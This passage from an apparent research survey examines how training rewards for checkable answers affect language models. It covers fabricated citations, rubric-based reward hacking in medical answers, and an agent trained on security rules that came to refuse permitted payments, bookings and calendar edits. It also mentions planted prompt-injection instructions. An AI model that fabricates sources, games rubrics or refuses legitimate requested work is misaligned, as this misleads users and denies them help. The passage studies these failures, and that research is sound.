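A whole-answer penalty also favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is entirely right only 36% of the time, while an answer with 5 claims is entirely right 77% of the time. If the score is instead the share of claims that pass, a model can raise it by adding safe, trivial claims.

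*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared two such rewards. The verifier checked factual claims against web pages the researchers had collected, so the model didn't choose the evidence. The whole-answer reward was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The other reward, VeriScore, was based on the share of claims the pages supported. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare the quality of answers to open-ended requests.

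| | Starting model | Whole-answer reward | Share-of-claims reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

Both rewards made the answers more accurate, but only the whole-answer reward preserved their quality. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model trained on VeriScore tended towards generalities and irrelevant facts. However, when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, the model trained on the whole-answer reward wrote very short, uninformative answers.

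The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing the whole answer, because the whole-answer verifier checked for contradictions while VeriScore checked for support. Quality still fell when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward, though an answer needed support for only half of its claims to pass. Quality also fell when they rewarded the share of claims that the pages did not contradict. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining an all-or-nothing reward with a verifier that checks the answer as a whole.

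### GopherCite and verified quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that automated the quotation check. The 280-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions from web pages and add a supporting quotation. As the model wrote the quotation, a program allowed only text that appeared word for word in the source.

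Raters then judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 of these comparisons.

GopherCite's training covered quotation and support. Neither the raters nor the reward model saw the rest of the source, which made rating faster but left the reward unable to penalize a quotation for misrepresenting the page it came from.

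The best version gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest reward model scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%. Reinforcement learning raised the share of good first answers from 50.4% to 60.9% on the factual questions and from 36.4% to 46.3% on the explanation questions. However, the 80% result on factual questions came from a model without reinforcement learning, which generated 64 answers per question, and the reward model was used to select one.

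Menick and colleagues warn that a supporting quotation does not make a claim true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

The format encouraged this mistake because a model that has to quote a source can easily find the slogan, but may not find a page saying that Red Bull doesn't give people wings. The true answer would therefore have looked less well supported than the false one.

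### Are fake citations reward hacking?

If raters reward citations without looking them up, an invented reference can get as much reward as a real one. Naboulsi tested whether models fabricate references for this reason or because they can't recall the right ones. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but obscure works, and a third about works that don't exist. Twelve versions of openly available models answered each question under four prompts. Each of three model families had one version from before post-training and three from successive stages of it. Post-training is the instruction, preference and reinforcement training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

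| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises fabrication most for obscure works | Not supported |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more after post-training | Supported |
| A model's internal activations distinguish fake citations from real ones | Not tested on the planned 70-billion-parameter model |
| A judge that sees only surface features prefers post-trained answers | Supported, mainly because they contain more citations |

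On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the final stage. But fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works, which a model should be better able to recall. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted difference between the two groups. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but the difference still did not appear.

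Much of the overall increase in fabrication came from models citing more. In one model family, 5.3% of answers contained a citation before post-training and 76.3% did at the end. Most of the increase in fabrication had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. This weakens the claim that rewards caused the increase, although the examples themselves may have favoured answers that looked well sourced.

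Prompts that asked for at least two citations raised the share of answers with fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the original base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. One of the later base models fabricated more when asked for citations, so the drop doesn't hold for all base models.

Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had even one fake reference, so adding citations raises the rate even if each one is no more likely to be fake. If each citation had an independent 30% chance of being fake, going from one citation to two would raise the share of answers counted as fabricated from 30% to 51%. In the enlarged set of models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the prompt's extra effect after post-training from 6.75 to 2.28.

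The judge in the last row of the table preferred post-trained answers in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, and nearly all the pairs were ties. A reward that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour models that fabricate more, but there is no sign that convincing-looking details add much beyond the number of citations.

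Naboulsi used a different model, with eight billion parameters, to study activations. A classifier trained on that model's citations ranked a fake above a real one in 88.6% of pairs, while one trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance. The first classifier might help auditors choose which citations to check, but its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents whether a citation is fake.

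### How often the study's own audit was wrong

Looking up references in databases was a poor test by itself. It was correct for only 46% of the 50 citations that Naboulsi checked by hand. Adding a language model with web search raised accuracy to 96%, but 88% of the citations were real, so always answering "real" would have been nearly as accurate.

A harder test used 150 citations, with more fakes. The combined audit caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of its fabrication verdicts were correct. Its weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". Of 20 citations that the database lookup alone had marked as real, only 12 were real. Naboulsi therefore had the model judge re-examine 6,852 citations, which raised the estimated difference in how the two groups responded to the prompt from 33.5 to 47.8 percentage points.

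The judge's behavior also changed partway through the study. The share of verdicts it reached without recorded checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share of fabrication verdicts rose from 37% to 49%. Its checking later recovered, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern. Tests found no clear sign that this distorted the comparison between training stages, but the absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between stages. Naboulsi was also the only person who labeled citations by hand.

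He answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they may invent references just because a user asked for some. To separate this explanation from the effect of rewarding unchecked citations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without that reward. The judge never used its category for real works that fail to support the claim, so the results concern only whether the cited works exist.

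### Training with citation checks

Several recent systems include citation checks in the reward. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to do research, first measures the share of citations that lead to a retrieved passage. A model judge then gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needed a source and 1 if it didn't, so the model can't avoid the check by leaving out the citation.

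*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights citation support at 0.6 and citation format at 0.4, so an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing could still earn 0.4. The paper's judge also counts a claim as fully supported when the passage backs most of the information in it, so a claim with a false detail can still pass.

Other rewards target narrower skills. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a published passage originally cited, so an equally good alternative earns no credit. *FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for identifying errors in its own citations and for correcting them. *MCite-RL* (2026) covers answers that draw on visual sources. Without a citation reward, citation precision rose slightly but soon levelled off. Adding the reward improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

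*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* reports citation accuracy alongside people's opinions of the whole text. A program compares each reference in a peer review or rebuttal with the papers the model retrieved. If even one reference has no match, the whole output loses 1 point but keeps its other rewards. The reward also penalizes duplicate references and too many citations per source, which limits padding.

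| Model | Reviews: grounding score | Reviews: preferred to human | Rebuttals: grounding score | Rebuttals: preferred to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.82 | 80% | −0.70 | 70% |
| After training | 0.86 | 85% | 0.86 | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | −0.46 | 90% | −0.70 | 55% |

The share of reviews with only matched references rose from about 9% to 93%, if such a review scores 1, as the averages suggest. Quality did not suffer, but the gains in preference are small. The preference percentages are all multiples of 5, so each may come from as few as 20 comparisons. The reward also included similarity to human reviews, which could explain some of the gain. People liked GPT-5.2's reviews best despite their poor grounding score, so preference is a weak test of whether references are sound.

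The grounding score counts a real paper as a failure if the model remembered it but did not retrieve it, so the untrained models score lower than they would if the test only checked whether papers exist. A retrieved paper also passes even if it contradicts the claim. The researchers say that fabricated citations and misattributed claims still occur occasionally.

### Sources the answer leaves out

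An answer can pass all four checks and still mislead. Suppose it cites one trial in which a drug worked and omits five in which it didn't. The cited trial exists, and the answer quotes it accurately and fairly. Checking more citations can't reveal the other five, because the auditor samples only from the sources the answer cites.

When researchers already know which facts an answer should cite, they can reward it for covering them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a model judge a list of the facts needed to support the correct answer. The judge counts how many of them the citations cover and rates redundant or irrelevant citations on a scale from 0 to 3. But nobody has that list for a new question, and a list of supporting facts may leave out contrary ones.

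Alternatively, the auditor can search for evidence itself. Menick and colleagues suggest an adversary that looks for evidence against a claim, as in debate, and uses further quotations to expose a misleading quotation. Chen and colleagues' verifier also drew on pages the model had not chosen, but it looked only for contradictions, so it would pass the answer about the drug, in which every statement is true.

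*Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to find evidence and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The reward depends on both the verdict and the evidence, and it is lower when the model gets the verdict right without finding enough of the true evidence. This reduces the reward for lucky guesses, but it requires training questions with known evidence.

An auditor rewarded for every contrary source would also have an incentive to cherry-pick, like the critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment that learned to call correct solutions wrong. Its sources should therefore go through the same four checks, and it should earn a reward only if a judge who sees both sides finds that the omission changes the conclusion. The developer also has to limit the search, since an auditor could look for contrary evidence indefinitely.

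Menick and colleagues would extend the adversary to claims that no short quotation can prove, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim would stand if the adversary failed to find a counterexample. A failed search is reasonable evidence about US presidents, whose careers are well documented, but much weaker evidence that no patient has ever had a particular side effect, because the relevant case may never have been published.

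## What happens to useful work that is hard to check

An audit can't show whether a hunch about the next experiment is a good one, or whether someone should leave a job. A reward for checkability gives little or nothing for such work, so training moves the model towards answers that a verifier can confirm. Developers may not notice the loss, because the scores they watch cover only what the verifier can judge. Better verifiers increase the reward for checkable work but not for work that can't be checked.

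### Two tasks and one measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in employees' pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* examines jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

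In the model, workers are willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage but dislike doing more. If their dislike depends only on total effort, even a small bonus for the measured task leads them to put all their effort into it. So if the other task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

Tasks don't always compete this strongly. If the measure is exact and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is:

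bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that task. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1 and the tasks don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If effort on one task lowers the cost of effort on the other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be above 1.

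The objection to rewarding checkability depends on whether improving the checkable qualities of a piece of work worsens the uncheckable ones. Careful reasoning may improve both, but a paragraph of citations takes up space that a useful suggestion could have filled.

### The argument applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI models, whose limited resource is computation. They assume that a model divides its effort as if it gave each quality a weight:

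- measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*

Here *w* is how much the developer values the quality, and *r* is its weight in the reward. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model's behaviour follows the reward rather than the developer's aims.

In one example, two qualities matter equally (*w* = 1), λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

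| Reward weight *r* on the measured quality | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the other | Total value, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 89% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 83% |

The row with no reward corresponds to the fixed wage. It gives the best result here only because total effort is fixed and the model already gives both qualities equal weight. A real model also needs rewards to learn the task.

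Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and normally get less. They call this distortion inevitable, but it can be tiny. If λ is 0.1 and *r* is 1, the split is 55% to 45% and the loss is about 0.1%. (They also claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever *r* is below *w*. That can't be right in general, because in the example above an *r* of 0.5 still draws 69% of the effort.)

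Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own check. If every tool and every pair needs a check, 5 tools need 15 checks and 20 tools need 210. A developer who can run three checks per tool would cover all 15 but only 60 of the 210. Wang and Huang report no experiments, and they concede that the distortion is smaller when qualities are correlated, because work on a measured quality then also improves an unmeasured one.

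Rewarding only a narrow, well-defined part of a task usually doesn't keep training safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a reward leaves out some terms, there is rarely a guarantee that optimizing the rest won't make performance on the full task worse.

### Checklists in medicine

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats neglect of unmeasured qualities as a separate kind of reward hacking and warns against pooling it with other kinds, such as tampering with tests. Evidence for narrowing therefore has to come from studies that measured something the reward left out.

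The best such studies train models on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a strong model as the verifier. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

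On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once.

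*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for each item. In a simple sum, the right decision about an emergency can add no more reward than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to write. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

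Training then produced the behavior these incentives encourage. The medical rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while a score for appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that message. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness.

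The same study covers other kinds of work. The last two columns show how often each of two judges, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

Writing improved on every measure, even though a checklist might be expected to do the most damage there. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that writing models may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it. The science result depends almost entirely on which judge one trusts. The evidence of harm is therefore strong in medicine and mixed in science and dialogue, while in writing the evidence suggests a benefit.

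### Chat, fiction and research

Mathematics has the clearest checks, but a model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for other skills. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared such models with its own, which were trained on open-ended requests using a reward model. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in tests of chat and creative writing. This mainly shows that models do better on the kinds of task they were trained on. It doesn't show that mathematics training weakened the other skills, because the comparison didn't include each model's scores from before that training.

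*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Reinforcement learning changed the models' choice of words much less than supervised fine-tuning did, including on tasks that involve no reasoning. This smaller change makes a drastic loss of other skills less likely, but it doesn't prove that quality held up.

Narrowing can also happen within checkable work. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained on verifiable rewards solve more mathematics problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solve a wider range of problems when given enough attempts. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with GRPO on programming problems. This could matter for exploratory research, where one unusual idea may be worth more than many sound but familiar ones. None of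 these studies tested that directly.

Approval training isn't necessarily better than a checkable reward for open-ended work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes how models optimized for writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality. Any comparison should weigh the narrower range of work a checkable reward encourages against the polished but weak work that approval training tends to produce.

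### When the rules refuse legitimate work

A checker can also discourage useful work by rejecting it. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained an agent to follow written security rules while it handled banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the material the agent read contained planted instructions, such as to send money to an attacker. Developers normally use a program to block forbidden actions as they occur, but Yu also used it to help label training examples. Successful runs without a violation were labeled good, while runs with a violation were cut off just after the forbidden action and labeled bad.

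On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. The agent also completed slightly more tasks.

However, the rules were too strict for some of the tasks. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained an action that the program refused, and in 26 of those the refused action was what the user had asked for. One banking rule blocks a payment if the user hasn't named the recipient and the account has no history with them. Such a rule could stop the agent from paying a bill when the user names the bill but not the company. The method left these 26 runs out of the good examples, so the agent never learned that such actions could be right.

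The agent also learned to avoid some tools even when it was permitted to use them. Permitted uses of the payment tool fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and permitted calendar entries in travel tasks fell from 16.7 to none. It used two file tools, which had no rules, about as often as before. In travel, it completed 16.7% of tasks instead of 33.3%, and none of those that required it to change or create something. Its success on tasks requiring such changes barely moved across all three areas combined, because gains in office work offset the loss in travel. The travel result is fragile, though, because it comes from only two tasks of this kind, each tried under seven attacks, and a single training run.

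Yu also placed the agent in 41 situations that each had a permitted and a forbidden version. It never took the forbidden action, and it took the permitted one in 24.4% of cases, up from 19.5% before training. So the agent had learned to tell permitted payments and emails from forbidden ones, but it refused every hotel booking and calendar entry, permitted or not.

Training on a separate airline benchmark had a worse result. After the final stage, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It had no violations, so it would have looked perfect to a developer who checked only for those. It still succeeded 31.7% of the time, presumably because some tasks required no change.

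### Judgements that come without reasons

People recognise a friend's face instantly, but the features they describe, such as brown eyes and a round chin, fit thousands of other people. If a model had to justify an identification in writing, a reward for checkable reasons would favour features that are easy to describe over those that distinguish the face. An experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse may be equally hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues' game doesn't cover such judgements, because its verifier needs a written solution.

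A developer can still check a model's track record. If a model correctly identifies the person in 970 of 1,000 labelled photographs, users have good reason to trust its next identification without an explanation, as long as the new photograph resembles the old ones. This works for any question that eventually gets a clear answer. Turtel and colleagues, for example, rewarded forecasts without considering the reasons behind them.

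A track record doesn't show why a particular judgement is right, so it gives the user no warning about the other 30 photographs. There is also no track record for questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether a poem is moving or whether a neglected line of research deserved more time.

### How much of the loss matters

Some lost content is no loss at all. Nearly all the claims that Chen and colleagues' whole-answer reward removed from biographies were wrong.

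However, those were claims that a verifier could check. Uncheckable claims may well contain more errors, since nothing in training corrects them, but nobody can count those errors. Whether to keep uncheckable claims depends on how much harm a bad one does. In brainstorming, a bad idea might do a tenth as much harm as a good idea does good, in which case it is enough for one idea in ten to be good. A checkability reward is therefore most damaging where users can easily try out a suggestion themselves.

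Making answers easier to check could also give raters more time for work that is hard to check. Suppose raters have 100 hours a week and spend 60 of them on mathematics and code. If more checkable answers halve that time, they have 70 hours for advice and fiction instead of 40. This only helps if the developer uses the saved hours for such work, and the easiest choice may be to employ fewer raters.

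Finally, new methods may widen what can be checked:

- *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model to critique and compare pairs of creative texts, then uses its preferences as the reward.
- *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extracts features of content and style from a reference answer, so that fixed rules can look for them in new answers.
- *Aligning Autoresearch* proposes learning a reward that recognises expert writing.

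These methods extend training to new kinds of work, but they don't check answers the way a proof checker does. A model's preference between two stories is still a form of approval. Rules based on a reference answer may reward a text for containing the expected phrases and give no credit to a good answer that takes a different approach. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) avoids using a reward by starting with good existing texts and reconstructing a plausible line of thought behind each one.

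### Paying for usefulness separately

An obvious remedy is to add a reward for usefulness, which raters or a model give to the whole answer. This reward has to be large enough to compete with the one for checkability. If an answer has room for ten points and each checkable point earns a reward of 1, a model will fill the space with checkable points unless useful but uncheckable ones earn at least as much. But raising the reward for usefulness brings back the incentive to look useful, and lowering the reward for checkability weakens the protection against convincing errors.

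How the developer combines the scores also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Medical appropriateness after training was 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the simple sum, and the rubric score was also higher. The gain is useful, but 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

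Other researchers change what the reward covers. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some qualities declined as the total rubric score rose. They compare answers on each quality separately, so that a quality with many criteria can't outweigh the others, and use overall preferences to infer qualities that the rubric omits. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds an objective for precision. Compared with a reward for covering the rubric, it raised conciseness by 2.64 points on a seven-point scale and factual correctness by 0.76, without reducing completeness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomizes which criteria count, making it harder for a model to rely on a few easy ones.

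Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work instead. One employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. A developer could likewise train one model for checkable work and another for open-ended work. Kim and Lee's solver and translator are a limited version of this. But a second model adds cost, and many requests need both kinds of work. For example, a patient may want both an accurate account of the treatments and advice on how to tell the family.

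### Labels, task mixes and coverage

A developer can also let a model exempt a claim from the check by marking it as unverifiable. If a marked claim scores 0, the label works like "I don't know", and the model gets the most reward by marking every claim it isn't confident enough to assert, including ordinary facts that anyone could look up. Readers would then think a claim can't be checked when the model just doesn't know whether it's true.

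To prevent this, the developer can audit some of the labels and penalize the model for marking a checkable claim. If "I'm not sure" also gets a reward of 0, even a small penalty is enough, because the false label has no advantage over admitting uncertainty. But an auditor has to decide what counts as checkable, which depends on the verifier. An exemption also doesn't stop supported claims from crowding out marked ones, since a marked claim still gets less reward than a supported claim that takes up the same space.

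Fixing the mix of tasks in advance protects open-ended work more directly. A developer might decide that 40% of training prompts will ask for advice, ideas or fiction, each with a suitable reward. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so a story's score is never compared with a proof's. However, open-ended tasks need slower or less reliable judges, and no formula gives the right percentage. A fixed mix also can't protect the uncheckable parts of a mostly checkable answer. Yu tried similar balancing by limiting the bad examples for each tool to twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, but the agent still completed only 16.7% of travel tasks.

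None of these remedies shows the developer what useful work has been lost, so someone has to measure the loss. Wang and Huang recommend listing the qualities that matter, estimating how much each one is worth and how much the reward credits it, and monitoring those the reward under-credits most. Yu recommends a low-effort test before training, which is to run the checker on the untrained agent's work and see whether it refuses anything users requested. The test found wrongful refusals in five tasks under Yu's own rules, but training went ahead with the rules unchanged.

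During training, the developer can track qualities that the reward leaves out. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so an early test would have revealed most of the decline. These measurements have to stay out of the reward, or the model will learn to score well on them too. They also cover only qualities that someone thought to list. Blind comparisons of whole answers from before and after training can reveal changes in other qualities, but a developer shouldn't rely on a single model to make them, because the two judges disagreed sharply about science.
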